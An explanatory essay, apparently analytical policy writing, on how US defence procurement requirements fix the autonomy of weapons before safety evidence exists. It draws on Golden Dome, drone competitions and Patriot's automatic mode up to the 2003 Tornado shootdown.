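# How early requirements in defence procurement fix the autonomy of weapons

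## How weapons are specified and bought, and how their autonomy is described

Military procurement is how armed forces obtain weapons, vehicles and the services that keep them running. For a new weapon, it starts with a requirement, a formal statement of what the weapon must be able to do. Officials write this statement before development begins, often years before anyone can fire a prototype. Many modern weapons detect and follow targets without a human decision, and some can also choose which ones to attack. A weapon's degree of autonomy is the set of functions it performs without a human decision, above all selecting and engaging targets, together with the conditions under which it performs them.

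Requirements, senior officials' public commitments and money already spent are said to fix how much a weapon will decide for itself, and to do so before there is evidence that the weapon is safe. Judging this claim takes some knowledge of how armed forces buy weapons and what they mean by "autonomous".

### From a need to a weapon in service

Countries' rules for buying weapons vary a good deal, but *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds a typical cycle of six phases. To illustrate these phases, suppose that small attack drones keep hitting an air force's bases.

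In the first phase, planners assess the need. Their existing missiles can shoot drones down but cost too much and run out too soon, so they conclude that each base needs a cheap way to stop twenty drones arriving together. In the second phase, officers and engineers turn that need into technical requirements, which are figures that a supplier can build to and a tester can check: how far out the weapon must hit a drone, how many it may miss, how fast it must move on to the next, and how many people may crew it. In the third phase, the air force looks at what firms could offer and invites bids. One firm proposes a small interceptor drone, and another proposes a radar-guided gun. In the fourth phase, officials compare the bids, negotiate and choose the gun. In the fifth phase, the firm develops and builds the gun under contract, testers try it out, and the air force accepts it or sends it back.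 The process ends with a review of how the purchase turned out.

Before the first phase begins, national strategy and the defence budget determine which gaps planners look for and which they can afford to fill. Procurement can also be slow. Goussac and Boulanin give the example of the F-35 fighter, which US planners conceived in the mid-1990s and the manufacturer first delivered in 2011.

The traditional sequence resembles a waterfall. Each stage finishes before the next begins, and everyone assumes that the need will stay the same throughout. This suits aircraft and guns better than software. In the 1980s the software engineer Barry Boehm proposed a "spiral" instead, in which developers repeat the cycle of design, trial and revision several times. Systems that rely on machine learning need repeated training, testing and retraining, and Goussac and Boulanin note that for these systems the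 six phases often run at the same time and more than once. A military can also buy a product off the shelf, in which case some test results may exist before anybody writes the requirement. This is the reverse of the order assumed in the claim about timing.

### The American sequence

Most of the public record on these questions comes from the United States, where the buyer is the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). A requirement there normally begins in a military service, such as the Army or the Navy. The service's staff first describe a gap in what the force can do, then write a fuller document setting out how a new weapon should perform.

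The most important requirements in that document are called key performance parameters, and missing one can lead to a programme's review or cancellation. Each usually has two values, a threshold that the weapon must reach and an objective that the service would like it to reach. For the imaginary gun, the share of incoming drones that it must destroy would be an obvious candidate, unlike the weight of its ammunition boxes. If a programme runs into trouble, managers can give up an ordinary requirement to save money or time, but they cannot easily give up a key one.

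In the largest programmes, lettered milestone decisions separate the stages. Before Milestone B, contractors mature the technology and often build prototypes. At Milestone B, the department commits to formal development, the funded engineering of a weapon it intends to field. By then the military service normally has an approved requirement that includes key performance parameters. Milestone C, the production decision, typically allows a limited first run. A further decision on full-rate production follows once testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions.

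*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, defines two of these terms, formal development and fielding. Formal development begins at Milestone B for major programmes and, for the rest, after the preliminary design review, a check on the design at the end of the technology stage. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments, however the weapon was bought. If the air force gives a prototype gun to a base under attack, it has fielded the gun, even if nobody has decided to put it into production.

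### Who approves a requirement at the end of 2026

Until recently, major requirements needed approval from outside the service that wrote them. Under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS, they went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chairs the Council, and its members are the second-ranking officers of the services. The Council "validated" a requirement by confirming that the need was real and that the document described it properly. On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to dismantle this system within 120 days. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, the order returned responsibility for requirements to the services after 22 years.

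The Office of the Secretary of War's order, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025; one public copy is stamped 7 November), required the Council to stop validating the services' documents as far as the law allowed. A requirement now counts as joint only if the Vice Chairman signs a memorandum giving a legal basis for it, and the Joint Staff then has 15 days and one round of comments to deal with it. Each service handles all its other requirements alone. Congress wrote much the same change into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* lists the end of Council validation for service requirements alongside a new post, the portfolio acquisition executive, who manages a group of related programmes. A commentary on the act in the online defence journal War on the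 Rocks pointed out that the Council survives with a narrower role.

The replacement for JCIDS took effect on 15 January 2026. MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a briefing on the new rules, says that the Council now reviews requirements instead of validating them. A service approves its own requirement, in its own format, and then submits it. Reviewers check whether the weapon will work with other services' equipment, whether it duplicates something, and whether it relates to one of the operational problems the Council has ranked as most pressing. The Council's main job is now to produce that ranked list each year. It can still call in an existing programme if an issue comes up.

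Bodies outside a service now influence its requirements largely through funding. The Vice Chairman and the Deputy Secretary jointly chair a new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, which takes the highest-ranked problems and recommends funding for solutions from a reserve. The board can propose starting or ending programmes and, by exception, can single out one service's requirement for change or termination. The Office of the Secretary of War also created an office to run experiments with industry on the ranked problems and use the results to refine requirements. The services had to look for ways to buy before building, to experiment first, and to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost.

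Weapons take 12 years on average to reach the troops. *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the services were still finalising their new policies. GAO compared each service's plans with the practices of leading companies and found that the plans included some of them, such as letting stakeholders advise the managers of weapon portfolios. But the plans did not fully provide for iterative development or give those managers the power to make trade-offs. GAO attributed this partly to reluctance within the services to hand over that power, and partly to the difficulty of coordinating requirements, budgeting and acquisition, which had long been separate.

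It is hard to predict how this change will affect the autonomy of weapons. A service can now lower or drop a figure without going back to the other services, which ought to make a bad requirement easier to correct. But the change also removes a group of outsiders whose job was to question the figure before anyone built to it. The 2023 directive still assigns the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs the task of assessing requirements for autonomous weapons, including key performance parameters, but the joint validation system that could have given those assessments some authority no longer exists. At the usual pace, no weapon would yet have gone from first requirement to fielding under the new process, so there is no evidence yet of which effect is larger.

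### What "autonomous" means

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the official US categories of weapon autonomy are based on what the operator does, not on how advanced the technology is.

The U.S. Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that should engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's notice, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and home in at the end, but the operator must decide which targets to attack. A specific group is a particular set of targets, such as a given flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a model of aircraft. The crew of the anti-drone gun would therefore be selecting a target group if they picked out a cluster of drones on a screen, but not if they set the gun to fire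 at any drone of a certain type.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means they are designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An example is a gun that selects and fires on drones while a sergeant watches, ready to stop it.

People often describe the human as "in the loop" (the weapon is semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (supervised) or "out of the loop" (autonomous and unsupervised). The directive treats supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, not as the separate category these phrases suggest, because the power to halt an attack does not change who, or what, chose the target. Classifying a weapon as supervised does not establish whether the sergeant could react in time.

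Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous also depends partly on how it is used. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when no one is guiding them. The directive counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if it relies on crews to fire it in a way that maximises the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. If a crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded area, the seeker might find something else. A single weapon can also have both a semi-autonomous mode and an autonomous one, with a switch between them, so the anti-drone gun's autonomy can be described only for a particular mode.

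A weapon's autonomy cannot be reduced to one number, because it can vary with the function and the situation. Tracking may be fully automatic while the crew still selects targets, or selection may become automatic only when more than ten drones approach at once. Two guns may both select their own targets, one for five minutes in the airspace over a runway and the other for a week along a road that civilians use. A scale that gave them the same score would leave out most of what matters about them. The US government wrote in a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system".

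Engineers long used numbered scales to describe autonomy. In July 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department, criticised these "levels of autonomy" in a report called *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The task force thought the scales were of little use to designers because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator share the work. It advised the department to abandon the debate over levels. The first version of the directive, issued that November, used categories based on who selects the target.

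### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the claim that procurement fixes autonomy too early can take a more exact form.

1. Requirements settle a weapon's degree of autonomy.
2. Safety evidence comes only later.
3. By the time it comes, the choice is hard to change.
4. Formal review comes too late to alter the choice, or does not apply to the weapon at all.

If all four hold for a weapon, its makers decided how much it would do without human decisions before they could know whether that was safe, and any mistake is unlikely to be corrected later. They may hold for some weapons and not others.

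The first premise is stronger than it may look, because the requirement has to leave designers no practical alternative to automation, not just encourage it. If a gun that waits for an operator's choice and one that does not could both meet the required figures, then something other than the requirement decided between them.

The second claim holds for test results, since testers cannot try a gun that does not exist. But safety evidence also includes analysis, operating experience and anything else that bears on how often a weapon will engage something it should not. An air force that has operated an older automatic gun for a decade already has some of this evidence when it writes the next requirement. A service that experiments first, as the reforms encourage, may have more.

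The argument depends heavily on the third premise, because late evidence does little harm if officials can still act on it. "Hard to change" must therefore mean locked in, not just expensive or embarrassing to change. A choice is locked in when good evidence against it would no longer change it, because changing it costs too much or nobody is in a position to do so. An air force that keeps its gun's automatic mode because the trials went well is not locked in, however much it has spent.

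The fourth premise holds if either of its two alternatives is true. The United States requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but other weapons with a good deal of automation don't need this approval. Where approval is required, whether the premise holds depends on how much of the weapon's autonomy its requirements have already fixed by Milestone B.

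## How a requirement settles autonomy without naming it

Suppose the air force that wanted to stop twenty drones arriving together requires its radar to detect them at 4 km and its gun to destroy the last of them before it comes within 500 m. Drones flying at 40 m/s cover the 3.5 km between those points in just under 88 seconds, so the gun has a little over four seconds for each drone, including the time to swing the barrel round and fire. A sergeant who had to examine every drone and approve every shot could not keep up. The gun must therefore work through them by itself, although the air force did not ask for automation. Engineers call this a derived requirement, meaning one that follows from the stated requirements but is not written in any document.

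The requirement rules out approving each drone separately, but the sergeant could still select the whole cluster as a target group and order the gun to destroy it, which would keep the gun semi-autonomous. Requirements come closest to ruling out human selection of targets altogether when they limit reaction time, demand operation without a radio link, leave little room for communications equipment, or set the number of vehicles per operator.

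### Reaction time

In air defence, a person can use only the time that is left once the machinery has taken its share:

time for a human decision = (detection range − intercept range) / target speed − interceptor flight time − system delay

The detection range is the distance at which the sensors first pick up the target, and the intercept range is the distance at which the interceptor has to meet it. The system delay is the time the radar needs to establish a track plus the time the launcher needs to respond. As an illustration, a system might detect a target at 24 km and have to intercept it at 6 km, with 10 seconds of interceptor flight and 10 seconds of delay. A target moving at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 18 km in 60 seconds, which leaves the crew 40 seconds to decide. At 900 m/s, the target covers that distance in 20 seconds, and the flight and delay take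 up all of the crew's decision time.

A service that raises the target speed in its requirement from 300 to 900 m/s therefore removes the human decision unless it also changes something else. A better radar that detected the faster target at 60 km would restore the crew's 40 seconds. But the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ground radar until the missile is fairly close, so the service would have to put the radar on an aircraft to detect it early enough. A faster interceptor would help less, because it could save at most the 10 seconds the current one spends in flight. Even 40 seconds is short if several targets arrive together, since a crew facing four has 10 seconds for each. Air-defence systems such as Patriot have automatic modes for such attacks.

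A real requirement for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, has this problem. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, wants a constellation of orbiting interceptors that can hit missiles in their boost, midcourse and glide phases, with a demonstration by 2028. Hitting a missile in the boost phase, while its rocket motor is still burning, is the hard part. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk by Frederick Lamb (2026) to the American Physical Society, sets out the timing. A solid-fuelled intercontinental missile typically burns for about 170 seconds, and one fired at Seattle from the nearest Russian base would need only 150. The defence probably could not fire before 45 seconds had passed, even automatically. It would usually need at least 30 more to determine that the rocket was a missile on an attacking course, which would leave the interceptor about 75 seconds to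 reach it.

Lamb calculated that, with 30 seconds for assessment and one interceptor per target, the United States would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to defend its continental territory against a single missile, and 40,000 against ten. Allowing more time to decide would raise those numbers substantially, because an interceptor that leaves later cannot travel as far before the missile's motor burns out. As a rough estimate, if an interceptor's reach is proportional to its flight time, 15 extra seconds for a human decision would cut its reach by a fifth and the area it covers by about 36%, so the constellation would have to grow by more than half. A human decision is physically possible here, but it would require well over a thousand more satellites.

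Specifying "boost phase" largely settles how autonomous the weapon must be, because it leaves only seconds to act, while midcourse interception, later in the flight, allows minutes. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in August 2026 that operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". That could be a real choice for slower threats. Against a boosting missile, an operator who chose "none" would in practice miss, unless somebody had already paid for the extra interceptors.

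### Working without a radio link

Most small attack drones are remotely piloted, and the pilot loses the drone if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this link as the critical weakness of nearly all uncrewed systems in the war in Ukraine. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut it. A strike by one first-person-view drone, which the pilot flies through its onboard camera, typically takes three to six people.

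One Ukrainian response to jamming is a drone that can complete its attack after the link is cut. The pilot flies it towards the target and marks the target in the camera picture. Software then tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone into the target. Jamming is often worst close to the target, where the defenders keep their jammers, so the software takes over where the pilot is most likely to lose contact. A person has still selected the target, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous in US terms. But once the link is cut, the pilot can't call off the attack, or correct the drone if the software switches from a tank to the ambulance beside it.

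The earlier in its flight a drone loses contact with its operator, the more its designers must have automated. If the link fails in the last 500 m, the drone needs only to keep tracking a target that a person has already chosen. If it fails 5 km short of a moving convoy, the drone must search for the convoy, recognise it and choose a vehicle, or else abort the attack. Software for the first task is already common. Bondar and Mande report that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, although Russia has come closest with the V2U. A requirement that a drone "must operate under jamming" covers both cases, and the person who writes it may not notice how much they differ.

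The Pentagon's largest purchase of such drones shows how this works in a competition. In April 2026, *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through the defence contracting channel S2MARTS, invited firms to compete in the second phase of a $1.1 billion programme. In the long-range category, drones must hit targets 5 to 20 km away, beyond the pilot's line of sight, and withstand jamming of radio and satellite navigation. They must have a wireless command link. Makers may add an optical fibre that unspools behind the drone, but testers will also fly it without the fibre.

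The request then lists features of "particular interest", including automatic target recognition, locking on to a target's pixels, control of several drones by one operator, and onboard logic that continues the mission "after the command link is severed". It says that none of these is mandatory, but that the government expects drones with advanced features to do better than ones that need continuous manual piloting. In each category, the top firm could expect an order for 8,000 drones and the fifth an order for 4,000. After the contest, the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

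A firm reading this has a strong reason to add autonomy, though no official has had to require it. The ranking puts pressure on any firm whose drones crash under jamming while a rival's keep flying, because it needs a solution before the next contest. The government publishes the results but not its scoring method, so outsiders cannot tell how much autonomy affected the scores. The pressure is unlikely to ease. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the programme's page for bidders, describes more complex missions in the third-phase request of 28 September 2026. The documents for that phase also include a software safety programme for armed drones.

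Jamming does not have to lead to autonomy, however. A year earlier the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the department, had posed almost the same problem in *Project G.I* (2025). It too wanted to strike targets at 20 km and ideally beyond, against an opponent who contests the whole radio spectrum. But its example of a desirable solution was one that could "guarantee two-way communication between the platform and operator". It mentioned directional antennas, fibre optics and mesh networks, in which several radios relay each other's signals, as methods that had worked in combat. DIU thus asked firms to keep the operator connected, while another office of the same department responded to the same threat by encouraging drones that could do without the operator.

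Another office, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, asked for autonomy outright. Its *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) sought swarms of at least four small drones for a demonstration. The swarms were to complete missions autonomously from end to end where communications are denied or limited. These missions included "Find, Fix, Finish", the military phrase for locating a target and destroying it. The office also wanted the swarms "under meaningful human command". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) quotes a further request for "minimal operator intervention" in controlling them.

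If the link is intermittent, an operator might still confirm targets while it is working. If it is gone, human command can only mean instructions given beforehand, such as an area to search, the types of target to attack and a time to stop. The solicitation specifies the autonomy but leaves readers to infer the human role. Even a demonstration can leave that role unclear. In the first Swarm Forge experiment, in January 2026, a leader drone directed three others into three mock tanks. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, the firm whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, 2026).

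### Room for a radio

Whether a firm can keep the operator connected depends partly on what the drone can carry. A jam-resistant link adds weight, uses power and costs money, and requirements usually limit all three for reasons unrelated to human control. The long-range drone in the Drone Dominance request must carry a warhead of at least 2 kg and be portable by a squad or platoon. The government pays a fixed $4,500 per drone, excluding the munition. A heavier radio or a 20 km spool of fibre leaves less weight for the battery or the warhead. Tracking software can use the camera already on board and may need only a small extra processor. Although none of these limits refers to autonomy, they make it an easier way to deal with jamming than a jam-resistant link.

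There is a way round this, which the request allows. Firms may supply relay drones and ground equipment as reusable kit, so some of the communications burden can move off the aircraft that explodes. They deliver one set of this kit for every twenty attack drones. (That ratio describes what arrives in the crates. It does not mean that one person flies twenty drones at once.)

The trade-off nearly disappears on a large aircraft, which has room for the equipment that keeps a person in contact. Proposals for DIU's *Massed Modular Aircraft*, a cheaper drone that could also do the work of today's MQ-9A Reaper, were due in July 2026. It must carry at least 2,800 pounds over a combat radius of 2,300 nautical miles, with 25 kilowatts of power available for equipment. DIU wants it to have both satellite and mesh communications. If the main link fails or becomes badly degraded, the aircraft is required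 only to be able to taxi, take off, land and divert to another airfield, none of which involves choosing a target.

### The number of vehicles per operator

The same solicitation asks for a "one-to-many operator-to-UAS control ratio", meaning that one person should control several aircraft, and does not say how many. The number makes a great difference. Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate it with a formula called fan-out, which Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied to drones:

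vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to bring it back up, including working out what is wrong. For illustration, suppose each drone can run unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. One operator can manage five, attending to the other four while the first runs unattended. If the requirement is for twenty drones per operator and the neglect time stays the same, each interaction must shrink to about 6 seconds. If interactions still take 30 seconds, each drone must run unattended for nine and a half minutes. Either way, the designers have to hand work over to the software.

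Six seconds is very little time. *FleetScape* (2026), which tested ways of controlling fleets of inspection drones, reports that in pilot studies taking manual control of one drone occupied a person for about 38 seconds, including the time to grasp the situation.

Delays reduce the number of vehicles an operator can manage. The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help, but two may need help at once, and sometimes the operator does not notice. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds on average, the operator can manage three instead of five. They then measured such delays in a simulation where people supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Including the delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and the largest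 cause was operators failing to notice that a drone needed help. Even with highly automated software that called on the operator only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a forecast.

The formula treats the vehicles as independent, so an operator can control more of them than it predicts by giving one order to many. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by a team that worked on swarms for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, explains that a command shared among several robots takes up less of the operator's time for each. It cites earlier work in which one person could command eight to twelve robots. In DARPA's field trials, one person supervised 100 air and ground robots, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations.

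In January 2026, DIU offered $100 million in prizes for software of this kind, an "orchestrator" that would turn one person's plain-English orders into instructions for a group of uncrewed vehicles. Under the guidance to firms, quoted by Breaking Defense, the software must work with intermittent communications and show operators the true state of the link, "preventing false assumptions of control". In the official announcement (DIU, 2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell's results suggest that this will be the hardest part to deliver, since their operators lost track of what was happening with only four drones.

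A high number of vehicles per operator forces designers to automate flying, navigation and coordination, but not necessarily the choice of targets. If twenty drones patrol for hours and together find one possible target every ten minutes, the operator has time to look at each. If all twenty find targets within the same minute, the operator has three seconds for each. If the targets are bridges at known positions, a person can select all of them before launch, however many drones strike at once. The timing of the attacks therefore matters more than the ratio. Under the Drone Dominance request, drones are expected to be able to strike several moving and stationary targets "in rapid succession". For a lone operator with many drones, meeting that expectation could remove more human judgment than the ratio does.

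### Threats, alternatives and control by design

A fair objection is that the requirement only records a degree of autonomy that the threat has already made necessary. Officials in Washington do not control how fast a Russian missile burns its fuel, and jammers were bringing down Ukrainian drones before the Pentagon asked for a solution. If the objection is right, rewriting the requirement to give humans more control would produce a weapon that does not work.

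The objection is strongest for a ship or base that must defend itself against whatever arrives. But a requirement also records choices about which threats to meet, how many at once, and at what cost. Golden Dome reflects both the threat and the buyer's choices. Lamb explains that advocates want to intercept missiles in the boost phase because countermeasures can defeat midcourse defences, and because interceptors on land, ships or aircraft cannot reach the missiles in time from safe positions. Those are facts about the threat, but the United States still chose to seek a boost-phase defence, knowing how few seconds one allows. The buyer of the attack drones has more freedom, since it chose the range, warhead and price.

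A single requirement seldom leaves only one possible design, as the fibres and antennas of Project G.I. show, but several requirements together can leave far fewer options. A firm might be able to meet the jamming requirement with a better radio, the warhead requirement with a bigger drone and the price with cheaper parts, yet be unable to meet all three at once without reducing the operator's role. The published figures for the Drone Dominance drones make autonomy attractive, but they do not establish whether it is unavoidable.

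Early specification can also protect human control. One example is DIU's *Suitable Warfighting Adaptive Payloads (SWAP-USV)*, a competition for uncrewed boats that launch attack drones, with first proposals due in August 2026. DIU wants communications resilient enough for direct supervision, operators who keep "positive control" of boats and drones throughout the mission, and precision attacks "under operator command". It describes autonomous navigation, patrolling and interception as "desired but not required".

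To qualify for a prize under the same solicitation, however, the boats must pass trials that include autonomous navigation under active jamming, and the judges also consider how much manual supervision the system needs. In practice, a firm has to automate navigation even though the solicitation describes this as optional. The operator still selects the targets, because the document specifies this and no test contradicts it.

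Tate and Sparrow (2018) argued in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that the division of work between people and machines has to be part of the design, because developers cannot sort it out once the system exists. This is a reason to write the human role down early. Goussac and Boulanin likewise want states to consider the principles of responsible use when they specify requirements, instead of retrofitting them. Tate and Sparrow also pointed out that an engineer can work out from the expected traffic what sort of bridge to build, but no comparable science connects the performance required of an autonomous system with a design that will achieve it. Officials who write such a requirement may therefore be unable to foresee all its consequences, some of which will emerge only through experiment.

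### Which requirements leave a choice

One way to test whether a requirement settles autonomy is to sketch a design in which a person selects the targets, then check it against every figure in the document at once. Few such designs could meet a requirement to stop very fast missiles that the sensors cannot detect any earlier, to hunt moving targets beyond the point where the communications link fails, or to let one operator attack many newly found targets at once. In these cases the first premise holds in its strict form, although a person may still decide when to switch the weapon on and where it may operate.

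Requirements leave the degree of autonomy much more open when the communications link need only survive until someone has marked the target, when the targets are fixed and known beforehand, or when the vehicle is big enough to carry good communications. Humans can also still select the targets when a requirement demands many vehicles per operator, if the attacks are spread out, or when it calls for missile defence outside the boost phase. If a weapon bought to requirements like these selects its own targets, that is because of a later decision, perhaps about cost or winning a competition, which the requirement at most made easier.

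The Massed Modular Aircraft has not yet reached that point. DIU lists the control ratio among its secondary attributes and says that many of the attributes are open to trade-offs. Under the fan-out formula, if "one-to-many" means two aircraft, each must be able to operate alone only for as long as the operator needs to deal with the other. If it means twenty, each must operate alone for nineteen times as long.

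## Human control in name and in effect: Patriot's automatic mode

Even when a requirement lets a person choose or veto targets, that person may have little influence over what the weapon does. Human control is nominal when someone at the console has the authority to intervene, and effective when that person also has the time, information and skill to change what the weapon does. A stop button gives the sergeant beside the anti-drone gun nominal control. But if the screen shows a returning helicopter with the same symbol as an attacking drone, the sergeant lacks effective control, however long the gun waits before firing.

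Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. A battery has a radar, a control van and up to eight launchers, and its crew can choose between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. US policy would class the first mode as semi-autonomous and the second as autonomous with an operator supervising. In either mode the crew can also abort a missile in flight, so a person nominally controls every shot.

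Much of the public record comes from John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and looked back on it in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). He studied the system before it entered service, warned the Army about its automatic mode, led an inquiry after Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, and then helped to test the repairs. He is therefore very well informed, but he also has a stake in having been right. Other British and American investigators confirm much of what he writes about the shootings, but his account of the earlier years is often the only one.

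### A mode from another weapon

In 1967 the Army awarded the contract to develop what became Patriot, according to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the 1991 Gulf War. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than the Hawk, the missile system before it. The automatic mode was so different that Hawley asked an engineer at the main contractor where its logic had come from. The engineer replied that it was adapted from the logic in Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

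Safeguard's task was to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone had authorised it to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was a reasonable design for that purpose, since people would tolerate a very high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one kind of object for another. Its crew could let the automatic mode run or stop it, but had few ways to influence which targets it engaged.

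Hawley worked on a series of studies between the late 1970s and January 1984, when by his account Patriot entered service. They suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its logic was "brittle", meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. Some in the Army still wanted to make automatic the normal mode, but the first systems came with guidance that crews should not use it. The mode stayed in the software, so only the guidance had to change for a commander to use it later.

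Hawley gives two reasons for including a mode that the guidance forbade. The first is that it was available from Safeguard and might prove useful in some Cold War emergency. The second, given later in the same report, is the need to survive a saturation attack, in which too many ballistic missiles arrive at once for human operators to cope. This second reason would make automation a derived requirement, as it was for the imaginary gun facing twenty drones. Hawley cites no requirements document for either reason. The Army history traces the research behind Patriot to Soviet work on ballistic missiles, so planners may have had missile defence in mind at the start. But the version the Army had in 1984, the first to reach the troops, could shoot down only aircraft. The studies had found automatic mode unsuitable for those targets, and the Army's guidance did not allow it for any mission that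 version could perform.

### How the exception became normal

The Army later gave Patriot the mission of intercepting short-range ballistic missiles, and began upgrading it for this in 1988. In August 1990 Iraq, which had hundreds of these missiles, invaded Kuwait. Only three of the interceptors best suited to the job, called PAC-2s, existed at the time, all at a test range in New Mexico. The Army sent them to Saudi Arabia with the word "experimental" still on their sides while factories rushed to make more. Patriot units launched 158 PAC-2s at Iraqi Scud missiles during the war.

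A Scud came down at about six times the speed of sound, so an extra 10 km of radar range would have given a crew only about five more seconds. Iraq's modifications also made its Scuds prone to break up as they fell, so five could look like fifteen on a radar screen. Hawley accepts that these engagements were too fast and complex for a person to take part in directly. Crews switched Patriot to automatic mode, and its computer fired the interceptors less than a minute before the Scuds would have landed.

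Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, although Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls. The Army became convinced that automatic mode worked. Boese recalls in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, an article for the Arms Control Association, that early reports had Patriot performing almost perfectly, but in 1992 congressional auditors found that the strongest evidence supported only about 9% of the reported intercepts. Other analysts put the figure lower. Some of the confidence that kept automatic mode in use into the next decade therefore rested on successes that may not have happened.

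In the same year, Hawley was reading the research on how people work with automation for a project at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school. He concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode, and he told the people responsible for the system and its training. By his account he failed to persuade them, so he set out the argument in a paper, which stayed unpublished.

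Some evidence of this warning survives in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994), which describes work from 1992 and 1993. It lists Patriot among the weapons whose operators were turning from controllers into monitors, and warns that such operators can lose track of the situation and let their skills decay. This confirms that Hawley was worried well before 2003, though the warning is about automated air defence in general. After the shootings, an Army investigator told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. The published version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), discusses the 2003 war, so it does not show how specific the original was.

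More specific warnings followed. Boese reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and that simulated engagements of friendly forces occurred again in April 2002. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its crews, reports that the software also sometimes misclassified objects the radar detected in operational tests. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army had also shortened that training and staffed Patriot with less experienced people.

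### Two friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery electronically queried the object to check whether it was friendly, but the Tornado's transponder did not respond, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not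 see. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had only a relayed link to their headquarters and a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. They fired in self-defence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found they had followed procedures and had not been negligent.

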